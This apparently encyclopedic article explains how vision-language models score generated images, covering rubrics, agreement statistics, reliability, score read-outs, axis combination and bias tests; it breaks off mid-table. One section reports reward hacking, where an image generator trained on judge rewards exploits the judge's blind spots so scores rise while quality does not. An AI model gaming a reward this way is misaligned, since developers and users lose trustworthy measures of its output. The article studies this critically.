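# Vision-language models as raters of generated outputs: reliability, self-preference and z-scores

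## What a model judge is and what its scores are used for

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. OpenAI's GPT-4V, from 2023, and Google's Gemini models are well-known examples. Because these models can describe pictures and follow written instructions about them, researchers also use them to grade pictures. They give the model an image generated by another model, along with grading instructions, and ask for a score. The same procedure works for captions, videos and rendered web pages. Researchers then use the scores to rank image generators on leaderboards or to help train the next generator.

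### An example

Suppose someone gives an image generator the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door, with two cats asleep on the step". (The example is invented.) The picture that comes back has the bicycle and the door. It has only one cat, though, and several spokes of the front wheel melt into the tyre. An evaluator sends the prompt and the picture to a vision-language model, along with these instructions:

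| Axis | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alignment | Main subject missing | Main subject right, a stated detail wrong | Every stated detail present |
| Absence of artifacts | Distortion ruins the image | Visible distortion in one object | No visible distortion |
| Aesthetic quality | Incoherent or unpleasant | Ordinary | Striking |

The reply might contain comments that the bicycle and door match the prompt, one cat is missing, the front wheel looks wrong and the light is pleasant, followed by three scores: 3 for prompt alignment, 3 for absence of artifacts and 4 for aesthetic quality. A few lines of code extract the scores, and the rest of the reply often goes unused.

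The **judge** is the vision-language model that gives the scores, and the **generator** is the model whose output the judge scores. People who do the judge's job are human raters. The **rubric** is the fixed written instruction on what to score and what each score level means. An **axis** is a quality in the rubric that gets its own score.

Real rubrics resemble the invented one. *GMO-E²DIT* (2026), a paper on editing e-commerce images, has Gemini-3 Pro score each edit from 1 to 10 on three axes: whether the edit carries out the instruction, whether the new content looks right, and whether the background stayed as it was. On the first axis, a 7 to 9 means "Minor omission or placement error" and a 4 to 6 means "Partial execution or some wrong operations". A missing cat could fall under either. Such wording narrows the choice of score but doesn't fully determine it, for human raters as well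 as model judges.

### One output at a time, or two

The bicycle example is **pointwise** judging, in which the judge scores one output alone. In **pairwise** judging, the judge picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt, usually with the option of a tie. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried both in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* and pointed out that the number of judgments grows faster with pairwise judging. Ten images for one prompt take ten pointwise judgments but 45 pairwise ones. The 45 become 90 if the evaluator presents each pair in both orders, as they did, because a judge may favour whichever image comes first.

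Pairwise judging tends to be easier than pointwise scoring. Pointwise scores also imply a choice (the output with the higher score wins), so both methods can be tested on the same pairs. In telling a correct caption from a subtly wrong one, GPT-4V agreed with people 95% of the time in direct comparison and 86% of the time through its scores. On pairs of generated images, agreement fell to about 53% and 51%, compared with 33% for random choice among win, loss and tie. Those image pairs were hard, and some took human experts several minutes. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had models judge answers to questions about images across 14 datasets and also found that they agreed with people more on pairs than on scores.

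Pointwise scoring is still used because many applications require a score for a single output. A judgment that one image is better than another doesn't show whether either meets a minimum standard, since both could be bad.

### Evaluation and training

In **evaluation**, the scores are used to compare generators. Each generator responds to the same set of prompts, the judge scores every output, and the benchmark averages each generator's scores. Low cost is a large part of a model judge's appeal. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for images that combine several reference pictures, reports that a full pass over 1,241 tasks with two judges costs about $47 per generator, or roughly four cents a task.

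In **training**, developers use the scores to shape a model. The simplest way is to filter the training data. *CameraEditor* (2026), on changing the camera position in a picture, has a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, score each before-and-after pair from 0 to 10 on five axes, and keeps only pairs that clear a minimum on all five. Developers can also keep the scores as labels, as in the Pico-Banana-400K editing dataset, so that a model learns from the difference between good and bad outputs. Or they can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which shifts the generator towards the kinds of images that a reward model scores highly. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a Tencent report on a model for image generation and editing, rewards generated images for aesthetics, text rendering, visual naturalness and prompt alignment, the last judged under a rubric. For edits, it uses a checklist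 specific to each instruction.

A wrong score does different damage in the two uses. An evaluation can tolerate a good deal of error. Random mistakes shrink when scores are averaged over a thousand prompts, and a judge that marks every generator two points too low leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors are more harmful when they affect one generator more than another, especially if the generators are close. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another multi-reference benchmark, kept the images and questions fixed and changed only the judge. Under Gemini-3-Pro, the generators Seedream 5.0, Seedream 4.0 and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 78.8, 77.8 and 77.5. Under GPT-5.4 they scored 74.7, 75.5 and 75.2, so Seedream 5.0 fell from first to last among the three. The benchmark's top three places, held by other generators, did not change. Someone choosing the best of these three would have picked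 a different one under each judge, but the scoring would not have made the generators themselves any worse.

When scores are used for filtering, errors don't average out, because each score decides whether one example is kept or discarded. A constant error is no longer harmless either. If a judge scores every example one point too high, examples that should have fallen just below the threshold end up in the training data.

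Using the scores as rewards is riskier still, because training teaches the generator to exploit the judge's mistakes. In reward hacking, as this is called, the score rises but the quality it was supposed to measure does not. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro under four reward set-ups. The model mostly improved on the kind of metric it was trained on and got worse on others. Under all four, its images showed duplicated limbs, warped objects and bodies that merged into each other. The researchers then ran eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such defects. The best of the eight scored the clean image higher in 133 pairs. Most of these were specialised scoring models, not general vision-language models with a rubric, so the figures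 don't transfer directly to the judges described here, though the mechanism should. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes reward hacking to the fact that the generator keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed. If a judge overlooks fused spokes, that might change a benchmark result by a fraction of a point. When the same judge provides the reward, the generator can keep producing fused spokes whenever they come with something the judge scores highly.

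### From similarity metrics to prompted judges

Automatic scoring of images is older than model judges. Early metrics compared an output's pixels or structure with those of a reference image. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a reference by using CLIP, a network that turns an image and a text into two vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions when the two match. With $c$ for the caption's vector and $v$ for the image's, the score is $2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$. It tracked human ratings of literal captions better than metrics that relied on human-written reference captions. But it measures only the overall fit between image and text, and users cannot instruct it to look at the background or count balloons. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, lists counting and spatial relations among the things that similarity metrics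 cannot verify. Judges that take instructions were first used to evaluate text. In June 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that GPT-4, grading written answers, agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied votes. Zhang and colleagues tested such judges on images that November, and *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), whose judge writes a rationale before its score, followed in December. By 2026 the method was routine. *CPI-Bench* (2026) reports that image-editing evaluation has recently been moving from similarity metrics to vision-language judges, and builds its own judge of this kind.

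### The statistics

Most claims about judges rest on a handful of statistics, and five images are enough to show how they work. Suppose human raters and two judges score the same images from 1 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation | Pearson with humans | Spearman with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2.00 | | |
| Judge P | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
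| Judge Q | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 3.16 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The mean is the ordinary average. The **standard deviation** measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the human scores, the squared distances are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9, which average 4, so the standard deviation is 2. (Many programs divide by one less than the number of scores, which would give 2.24 here.) Image E's human score of 8 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its z-score is 1.5.

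**Pearson correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It multiplies each image's distance from one mean by its distance from the other, adds up the products and scales the total so that it always falls between −1 and 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

For Judge Q, the numerator is 29 and the denominator is about 31.6, so $r$ is 0.92. **Spearman correlation** is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores. Judge Q puts the five images in the same order as the human, so its Spearman correlation is 1 despite the uneven spacing. If it had swapped its scores for D and E, the correlation would have been 0.9.

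Judge P's correlations are both perfect, even though all its scores are two points too high. Correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or by a uniform stretch or squeeze of the scale. A high correlation therefore supports a ranking, but it can't justify a rule such as "keep everything above 7". Real correlations are well short of perfect. On correct captions, Zhang and colleagues found a Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.40 for GPT-4V and 0.16 for CLIPScore. On captions with deliberate errors, the correlations were 0.69 for GPT-4V and 0.10 for CLIPScore.

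For yes/no answers, researchers often report **Cohen's kappa**, which corrects agreement for luck. Say a human rater and a judge answer the same 100 questions and each says yes 80 times. They agree on 80 questions. That sounds good, but two people who said yes 80% of the time at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the pair actually covers:

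$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Zero means no better than luck, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The choice of statistic can change how reliable a judge looks. Zheng and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Pro with the majority vote of five people on 5,924 yes/no checklist questions and reported raw agreement of 0.853, a Spearman correlation of 0.862, a Pearson correlation of 0.643 and a kappa of 0.642. Kappa is lower than raw agreement because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here is about 0.59. The Spearman figure probably describes scores averaged over several questions, since Spearman and Pearson are identical on single yes/no answers. Averaging reduces noise, so a judge can look much more reliable on whole images or generators than on individual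 questions.

### Three questions about a judge's score

Repeatability and agreement with human judgment are separate requirements for a judge's scores. A judge that gave every output a 7 would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Evidence of repeatability also depends on what the researchers repeated. When Zheng and colleagues ran one part of their benchmark three times, Seedream 5.0 scored 81.3, 82.5 and 84.3, but they generated new images for each run, so the judge may account for only some of the variation.

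Scores may not be comparable across axes or judges. A 4 for aesthetics may be easy to get and a 4 for absence of artifacts rare, and one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to gemini-2.5-pro and to human raters in *TAILOR*, a benchmark of physical interactions such as driving in a nail with a book. For everyday scenes where the generator had to work out the result itself, the judge scored Google's image generator Nano-Banana-2 at 69% on following instructions, while the human raters scored it at 81%. The judge and the human raters mostly agreed on which generators were best, but they plainly were not using the same scale.

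Self-preference means scoring one's own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and family preference is the same bias toward related models, such as those from the same developer. In Zheng and colleagues' results, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 beats Google's Nano Banana Pro by 3.7 points when Google's Gemini-3-Pro is the judge and by 5.2 points when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is. Compared with the other judge, each is slightly more favourable to its own developer's generator. Family preference would produce that pattern, but so would a difference in which flaws the two judges detect. Zheng and colleagues conclude that differences in quality outweigh any family effect, which holds for the order of these two generators. Determining whether family preference explains the 1.5-point difference between the judges would require a measure of quality that comes from neither of them.

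## How a rubric and an image become a number

To score an image, the evaluator writes a rubric, sends it to the judge with the image, reads the axis scores from the reply and combines them into one number. VIEScore, the 2023 method mentioned above, already had all four steps.

### An early template

Ku and colleagues had the judge score two broad qualities. Semantic consistency means that the image matches what the user asked for, and perceptual quality means that it looks natural and undistorted. Each breaks down into sub-scores from 0 to 10. If a generator has to put a particular dog and a particular hat into one picture, for example, consistency has three sub-scores: fit with the prompt, resemblance to the dog and resemblance to the hat. Quality has two, for naturalness and distortion. The overall score is

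$$O = \sqrt{\min(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_i) \times \min(\beta_1, \dots, \beta_j)}$$

where the $\alpha$s are the consistency sub-scores and the $\beta$s the quality sub-scores. With 8, 9 and 4 for consistency and 7 and 6 for quality, the result is $\sqrt{4 \times 6} \approx 4.9$. Only the worst sub-score on each side counts, so a perfect dog doesn't make up for the wrong hat.

The test images came from 29 generators and covered seven tasks, with three human raters per image. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4o's overall scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.45 between human raters. GPT-4V reached 0.33 and LLaVA, an open model, 0.09. All of these judges are now old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. A correlation of 0.45 also means that the human raters often disagreed with each other, so coming close to it was only a modest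 achievement.

### Writing the rubric

Worded anchors are descriptions of score levels, like those in the bicycle rubric. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses them in Simple-V2V Bench, a test for generators that take their instructions from a picture, such as a page with colour swatches or a sketch. On the alignment axis, an 8 or 9 means "minor imperfections only" and a 1 or 2 means "core specification missing or unusable". The rubric also sets fixed deductions of three points for the wrong number of objects and four for the wrong colour. The judge must list every flaw before giving a score.

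Fixed deductions make a score easier to check. If the judge lists a wrong count and no other flaw, the alignment score should be 7. The deductions also treat a wrong colour as worse than a wrong count, which not every user would agree with. A language model writes from left to right, so its score can depend on the list of flaws only if the list comes first.

Human raters often have more to go on than a written rubric. In *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), raters had 15 to 20 example images for every score level on every axis. They also compared images made from the same prompt and adjusted scores by half a point. A judge that scores one image at a time can't make that comparison, and the examples would hardly fit into its prompt. They would take up about 307,000 tokens (the small units in which models read and write), assuming four axes, five levels, 15 images per level and 1,024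 tokens per image. Even a single example can do harm, at least with older judges. When Ku and colleagues added one to the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of perceptual quality fell from 0.34 to 0.12. The judges' written rationales suggested that they were confusing the example with the image they had to score.

A generic rubric works for any image but can miss the details that matter for a particular kind. Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026), in *Vision2Code*, measured the difference. In their benchmark, a model sees a chart, circuit diagram or other graphic and writes code to redraw it, and a judge compares the redrawn image with the original. Their generic rubric has the same four equally weighted criteria for every image: core information, layout, text accuracy and completeness. Their task-specific rubrics have four categories chosen for each of the 15 source datasets. Four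 people rated 180 pairs of images, and the judges' scores correlated with the average human rating as follows:

| Judge | Pearson, generic | Pearson, task-specific | Spearman, generic | Spearman, task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.785 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.807 | 0.849 | 0.820 | 0.861 |

The task-specific rubrics did better than the generic rubric in all four comparisons, though Qwen's ranking of the images hardly improved. Besides having different categories, the task-specific rubrics limit the total score after a severe error. The effect of those limits is discussed below, under combining the axes.

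Some evaluators go further and write a new rubric for every prompt. In Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RubricRL*, OpenAI's o4-mini reads the prompt and proposes yes/no criteria. It does this several times, with the aspects to cover in a different order each time, and then picks the ten most important criteria. For the bicycle prompt, these might include a red bicycle, a blue door and exactly two cats. The same model then looks at the generated image and gives each criterion a 1 if the image fully meets it and a 0 otherwise. The reward is the plain average, so an image that meets eight of the ten criteria gets 0.8. (The abstract describes weights that adapt to the prompt, but in the formula every criterion counts equally. Only the choice of criteria adapts.)

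Ten annotators checked 1,000 of these criteria. They found that 98.1% fitted the prompt, and that o4-mini's answers matched human judgments in 94.8% of cases. The model was weaker at counting, especially when objects overlapped, as in a group of zebras. Yes/no answers also don't show how severe a flaw is, so a wheel with one melted spoke and a completely ruined wheel both fail the criterion "no distortion in the wheels".

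A rubric can combine a checklist with scored axes. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this in SearchGen-Bench, which tests whether generators get facts about the world right. One prompt asks for the celebrity Yang Chaoyue in a Chinese field in the 1970s. One item on its checklist is whether the hoe has the traditional shape. Three axes written for this prompt cover her likeness (weight 0.4), historical accuracy (0.4) and atmosphere (0.2), and fixed axes such as image quality apply to every prompt. Each component gets a score from 0 to 100, and the final score is the mean of those that apply. Some components, such as text rendering, apply only to certain prompts, so the weight of image quality in the final score varies between prompts.

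### Numbers or words

The scale can use numbers or words. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the two with 15 judges, using pairs of images in which one matched the prompt better. It counted how often each judge preferred the better image, with ties as errors. The abstract reports that judges generally give more accurate and stable feedback when the scale uses words rather than numbers, and the published version, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), repeats this.

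The detailed results for prompt alignment are less clear. Average accuracy was 37.6% when the models used a scale from 0 to 10 and 35.6% when they used a five-step verbal scale from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". All four closed models, including GPT-4o, did better with numbers, as did seven of the 11 open models. Some of the others did much better with words, such as Qwen-VL-Chat, which went from 31.1% to 55.5%. None of these models is current, and the study is better evidence that the choice of scale affects accuracy than that verbal scales are the right choice.

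*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of text judges, also found that no scale was always best. It tested five ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, with small open models. Each range was best for at least one of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the scale using examples with human scores worked better on new examples than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

### One call or several

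An evaluator can request all axis scores in one call or make a separate call for each axis. A single call uses less compute because the judge processes the image only once. Separate calls keep earlier scores out of the judge's context, which may reduce the halo effect, where one overall impression influences the score on every axis.

Separate calls also let the evaluator give the judge different material for each axis. Ku and colleagues used two steps, giving the judge the user's instructions, any input images and the output to rate consistency, but only the output to rate perceptual quality. When they also gave GPT-4V the inputs for the quality rating, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.43 to 0.23 on text-guided editing, and from 0.30 to 0.07 on pictures that combine several given objects. These drops are a good reason to leave out material that an axis doesn't need, but they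 don't show that separate calls help when the judge gets the same material in each. Direct evidence on that is scarce. Current practice varies. Jin and colleagues score one axis at a time, whereas Simple-V2V Bench gives the judge both the instruction page and the output to score quality and alignment.

### Reading the score from the reply

The simplest method is to extract the written digit, as in the bicycle example, but sometimes there is no usable digit. GPT-4V refused to judge some images because they looked like real people, and Ku and colleagues dropped those cases. Periasami and colleagues query the judge again if its reply is missing a category. If the generator's code produces no image, they assign a zero without running the judge. A zero lowers the generator's average, while dropping a case means the average is calculated from the remaining images.

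Even a valid digit leaves out information. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then writes the most probable one or draws one at random. Suppose that, at the point where the score belongs, the probabilities are 0.2 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5. The most probable digit is 4. The **expected score** instead weights each possible score $s$ by its probability:

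$$E[s] = \sum_s s \, P(s) = 3 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.3 = 4.1$$

Here it is for three images:

| Image | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most probable digit | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4 | 4.02 |

All three images get a 4, but the judge's probabilities lean towards 5 for the first and 3 for the second. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can have the same most probable digit, while the expected score keeps more of the difference. To compute the expected score, a program first rescales the probabilities of the allowed scores so that they add up to 1. Scales that go up to 10 need care because some models write 10 as two tokens, so the probability of "1" covers both 1 and 10.

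In tests on text, the expected score usually works better than the most probable digit. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two across several judges and ways of asking in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, and the expected score picked the human-preferred answer more often in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, 17% of pairs tied on the digit, and the expected score chose the right answer in 72% of those ties. The JudgeMoE study by Liu and colleagues also found that the expected score did better in most runs.

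The expected score adds little for the third image in the table. If 98% of the probability is on 4 and the rest is on neighbouring digits, the expected score can't be more than 0.02 away from 4. Two such images will have the same digit and almost the same expected score, and a gap of a few hundredths may not reflect any real difference between them.

Reasoning before scoring tends to make a judge nearly certain of its score. Once it has written that a cat is missing and that this is a serious error, most of the probability falls on one digit. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a short explanation before the score cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. Switching from the digit to the expected score then raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.4%, compared with a rise from 84.0% to 88.0% without the explanation.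 Listing flaws before scoring could therefore lower accuracy when the evaluator uses expected scores. For GPT-4o the loss was only 0.6 percentage points, and a judge that has to search an image for defects may benefit more from writing them down than one that reads text.

Yes/no answers work the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes and divides by the total for yes and no. A checklist item could then count as 0.7 rather than 1. These methods require token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold or return only for the most likely few tokens. Averaging the digits from many replies approximates the expected score, but each reply requires another paid call.

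### Training a judge on score distributions

Z-Reward, which Jin and colleagues developed at Alibaba, is trained to give good expected scores. Human raters scored images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps on prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A model with 27 billion parameters, the teacher, learned from these scores. It writes out its reasoning and then produces a probability for each score level. Its training reward is higher when the expected score $\mu$ is close to the human score $\hat{s}$:

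$$r = 1 - \frac{|\mu - \hat{s}|}{5 - 1}$$

If the human score is 3.5 and the expected score is 4.1, the reward is 0.85. A second term rewards the teacher for getting the difference between two images right, and further terms train the probabilities directly. A smaller student model with 9 billion parameters then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities without reasoning. It uses one output token per score, whereas reasoning takes about 750.

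On pairs of images with different human scores, the teacher agreed with the human preference 89.6% of the time and the student 88.6%. Before training, the student agreed 65.6% of the time, and a version trained to reason for itself agreed 84.0%. So training on the teacher's score probabilities alone could pass on most of what the teacher gained from reasoning. The test set was the company's own and used the same kind of rubric and raters as the training data, so accuracy could be lower elsewhere.

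Jin and colleagues also tested the read-out by computing the training reward from the written score instead of the expected score. This made the resulting judge less accurate under both training methods they tried. They argue that this happens because a model may write a 4 for expected scores of both 3.8 and 4.2, so training can't reward the better one.

### Combining the axes

Many uses require one number per image, and the rule for combining axes decides how far a strength can make up for a weakness. A weighted mean multiplies each axis score by its weight and adds the results. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. The minimum is simply the lower score. Take one image that is beautiful but largely ignores the prompt, and another that is passable in both respects:

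| | Quality | Alignment | Mean (equal weights) | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful but off-prompt | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5.2 | 3 |
| Passable | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two images have the same mean. The passable one is slightly ahead on the geometric mean and far ahead on the minimum. An evaluator who cares more about alignment could give it a weight of 0.7, which brings the first image down to 4.8. Weights only have their intended effect if scores vary by similar amounts on each axis, since an axis with widely spread scores has more influence on the ranking. VIEScore's formula takes the minimum within each group of sub-scores and the geometric mean across the two groups, so a zero on any sub-score makes the whole score zero.

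Taking the minimum can leave one axis with almost no influence. In Simple-V2V Bench, the final score is ten times the lower of the quality and alignment scores. Liu and colleagues report that their own generator averaged 7.58 for quality and 2.03 for alignment on style transfer. Its final score was 20.3 out of 100, whereas a mean would have given it about 48. In all seven categories, the final score was practically ten times the alignment score. Taking the minimum makes sense if a good-looking picture of the wrong thing is useless, but the final score then barely reflects how good the pictures look.

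Vision2Code's task-specific rubrics use a weighted mean of category scores, capped at a set limit if either of the two most important categories falls below a threshold. Suppose a diagram has all its arrows reversed and gets 1 out of 5 for structure, which has a weight of 0.4, and 5 for everything else. The weighted mean is 3.4, which seems too high for a diagram with the wrong meaning, but a cap of 2 would lower the total to 2.

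Periasami and colleagues found that the caps mattered more than the weights. With equal weights, the Pearson correlation with human ratings barely changed, from 0.836 to 0.835 for the Qwen judge and from 0.849 to 0.844 for Kimi. Without the caps, it fell to 0.817 for Qwen and 0.832 for Kimi, both still higher than with the generic rubric. But Qwen's Spearman correlation without the caps was 0.794, lower than the 0.817 it reached with the generic rubric. The task-specific rubric's small advantage in ranking images with Qwen therefore seems to have depended on the caps.

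The order of the calculation also matters for any rule other than a weighted mean. Say a generator produces two images, one with quality 9 and alignment 3, the other with quality 3 and alignment 9. Taking the minimum for each image and then averaging gives 3, while averaging each axis and then taking the minimum gives 6, even though neither image is good overall. Simple-V2V Bench takes the minimum for each image first.

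## Whether the same output gets the same score twice

The calculations above treat each axis score as fixed, but if an evaluator sends the bicycle picture to the judge again with the same prompt and rubric, the prompt alignment score might be 4 instead of 3. This variation between answers to the same query is called **re-query noise**, and a judge with little of it is repeatable.

Repeatability is easy to confuse with stability and accuracy. A judge is stable if its scores stay the same under changes that don't affect quality, such as re-saving the file or swapping the order of two pictures. It is accurate if its scores match the quality of the pictures, which researchers usually check against human ratings.

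### Reliability as a ratio

Half a point of noise hardly matters if the images range from terrible to excellent, but it can scramble a ranking of images that are all about equally good. **Reliability** takes both the noise and the range into account. It is the share of the variance in scores (the square of the standard deviation) that reflects real differences between outputs:

$$R_1 = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

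Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between images and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance between repeat calls on the same image. If these are 1.0 and 0.5, one call has a reliability of 1.0 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. The mean of three independent calls has only a third of the noise variance, about 0.17, so its reliability is 1.0 / 1.17 ≈ 0.86. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of $k$ calls directly from that of one call:

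$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

In this example, reliability is 0.80 with two calls, 0.91 with five and 0.95 with ten. The cost rises in proportion to the number of calls, but each extra call improves reliability less than the one before.

A judge's reliability depends on the images it scores as well as on its noise. If the variance between images were 0.25 instead of 1.0, a judge with the same noise would have a reliability of 0.33. A judge can therefore look reliable on a test set full of failed images but be poor at distinguishing between the outputs of the best generators.

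Researchers usually estimate reliability with an intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between items with the variation between repeated scores for the same item. Individual scores can still change between runs when the correlation is high. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three models marked exam answers on 291 criteria, five times each. Their intraclass correlations were between 0.79 and 0.87, but they repeated their marks exactly on only 36% to 50% of the criteria. Most of the changes were small, with an average standard deviation of about 0.3 marks for the same answer. In *OpenVAM* (2026), a paper on predicting visual attention, a vision-language judge had an intraclass correlation of 0.94 over three runs.

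Averages over many items barely change even when individual scores do. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, a text judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got a different score on at least one run, yet no model's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. This consistency is good enough for a leaderboard, but not necessarily for filtering training data, which depends on individual scores.

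### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging repeat calls removes only errors that differ between the calls. If a judge marks everything one point too low, the mean of a hundred calls is also one point too low.

Some repeatable errors raise the reliability estimate. Suppose a judge takes two points off every dark image for no good reason. Because it does so on every call, the resulting gap between dark and bright images becomes part of the variance between images, which the formula treats as real. An intraclass correlation from repeat calls therefore measures repeatability, which equals reliability in the full sense only if the judge makes no repeatable mistakes.

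*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of text judges that score essays, found high repeatability but large errors. Nine of its 12 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four essay sets, even the best judge's typical error was at least as large as the typical gap between two trained human raters. The audit concludes that repeating calls makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

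Judges that see images can be just as consistent about things they haven't checked. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, gave 26 models questions about images, along with answers that other models had written, and had them score the answers from 1 to 10. The benchmark has 1,804 samples and nine kinds of alteration. Five of these take away or replace something the judge needs, such as the image or the question, so the score should fall. If an answer scored $y$ before the change and $\hat{y}$ after it, the sensitivity is the average of

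$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y}, 0)}{y - 1}$$

which is 0 if the score doesn't fall and 1 if it drops to the minimum. When a black rectangle replaced the image, the average sensitivity was 0.29, so an answer that had scored 8 would typically still score about 6. Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.91 and GPT-5.1 only 0.19. LLaVA-Critic-72B, an open model trained specifically for judging, had a variance of 0.0 across three runs but a sensitivity of 0.15. Running it again would give the same score with the same confidence, whether or not there was a picture to look at.

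Forcing judges to score answers about missing pictures doesn't explain the result. When Lee and colleagues let three judges decline, the judges declined between 7% and 26% of the samples, and on the rest their sensitivity to missing material was lower than before. Instructions to inspect the question, image and answer separately helped two of the three judges modestly.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the repeatability of models' judgements with their accuracy. It used ten scenes, each rendered in seven ways. Six models chose which of two renderings had more contrast, which was more colourful and which looked better overall. Each model saw each of the 210 pairs three times at temperature 1, which leaves some randomness in the replies. The researchers compared the models' choices with those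 of 20 people who had viewed the renderings on a calibrated display in a dark room.

| | Changed answers, colourfulness | Correlation with people | Changed answers, contrast | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.93 | 1.9% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 0.11 | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.9% | 0.77 | 4.4% | 0.75 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 14.9% | 0.89 | 17.8% | 0.14 |

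Claude was the most repeatable model on both qualities, but its contrast ranking was further from the human one than Gemini's or GPT's. InternVL changed its answers most often, yet came close to the human ranking on colourfulness. The Spearman correlations are rough because they cover only seven renderings, and a correlation of 0.54 could easily arise by chance. Even so, the models' repeatability did not show which of them were accurate here.

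### Changes that should make no difference

The other four alterations in MM-JudgeBias test stability. Changes such as transforming the image slightly or adding a redundant description of it don't affect the quality of the answer, so the score should stay the same. The score often changed, but those changes include the variation that comes from scoring the same input again, so it is hard to tell how much the alteration itself contributed.

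Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, measured each judge's noise separately. (An MLLM is a multimodal large language model, a category that includes vision-language models.) Their benchmark, EditJudgeBias, came out in October 2026 and contains 1,196 edited images, each with the original picture and the editing instruction. A judge rates instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation from 1 to 10. The five judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-4o with the VIEScore rubric. The researchers then added 13 cues, one at a time, that shouldn't affect the ratings:

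| Where the cue enters | Cues |
|---|---|
| The judge's prompt | A made-up claim that earlier reviewers rated the edit very highly; the name of the generator |
| The whole image | 20% more saturation; 20% more brightness; a warm, sharpening filter; a black border; a watermark; a word from the instruction across the top |
| Around the edited region | A red box; a magnified inset; a caption with the instruction; an unrelated sticker covering at most 4% of the picture |
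| The presentation | Two edits in reversed order |

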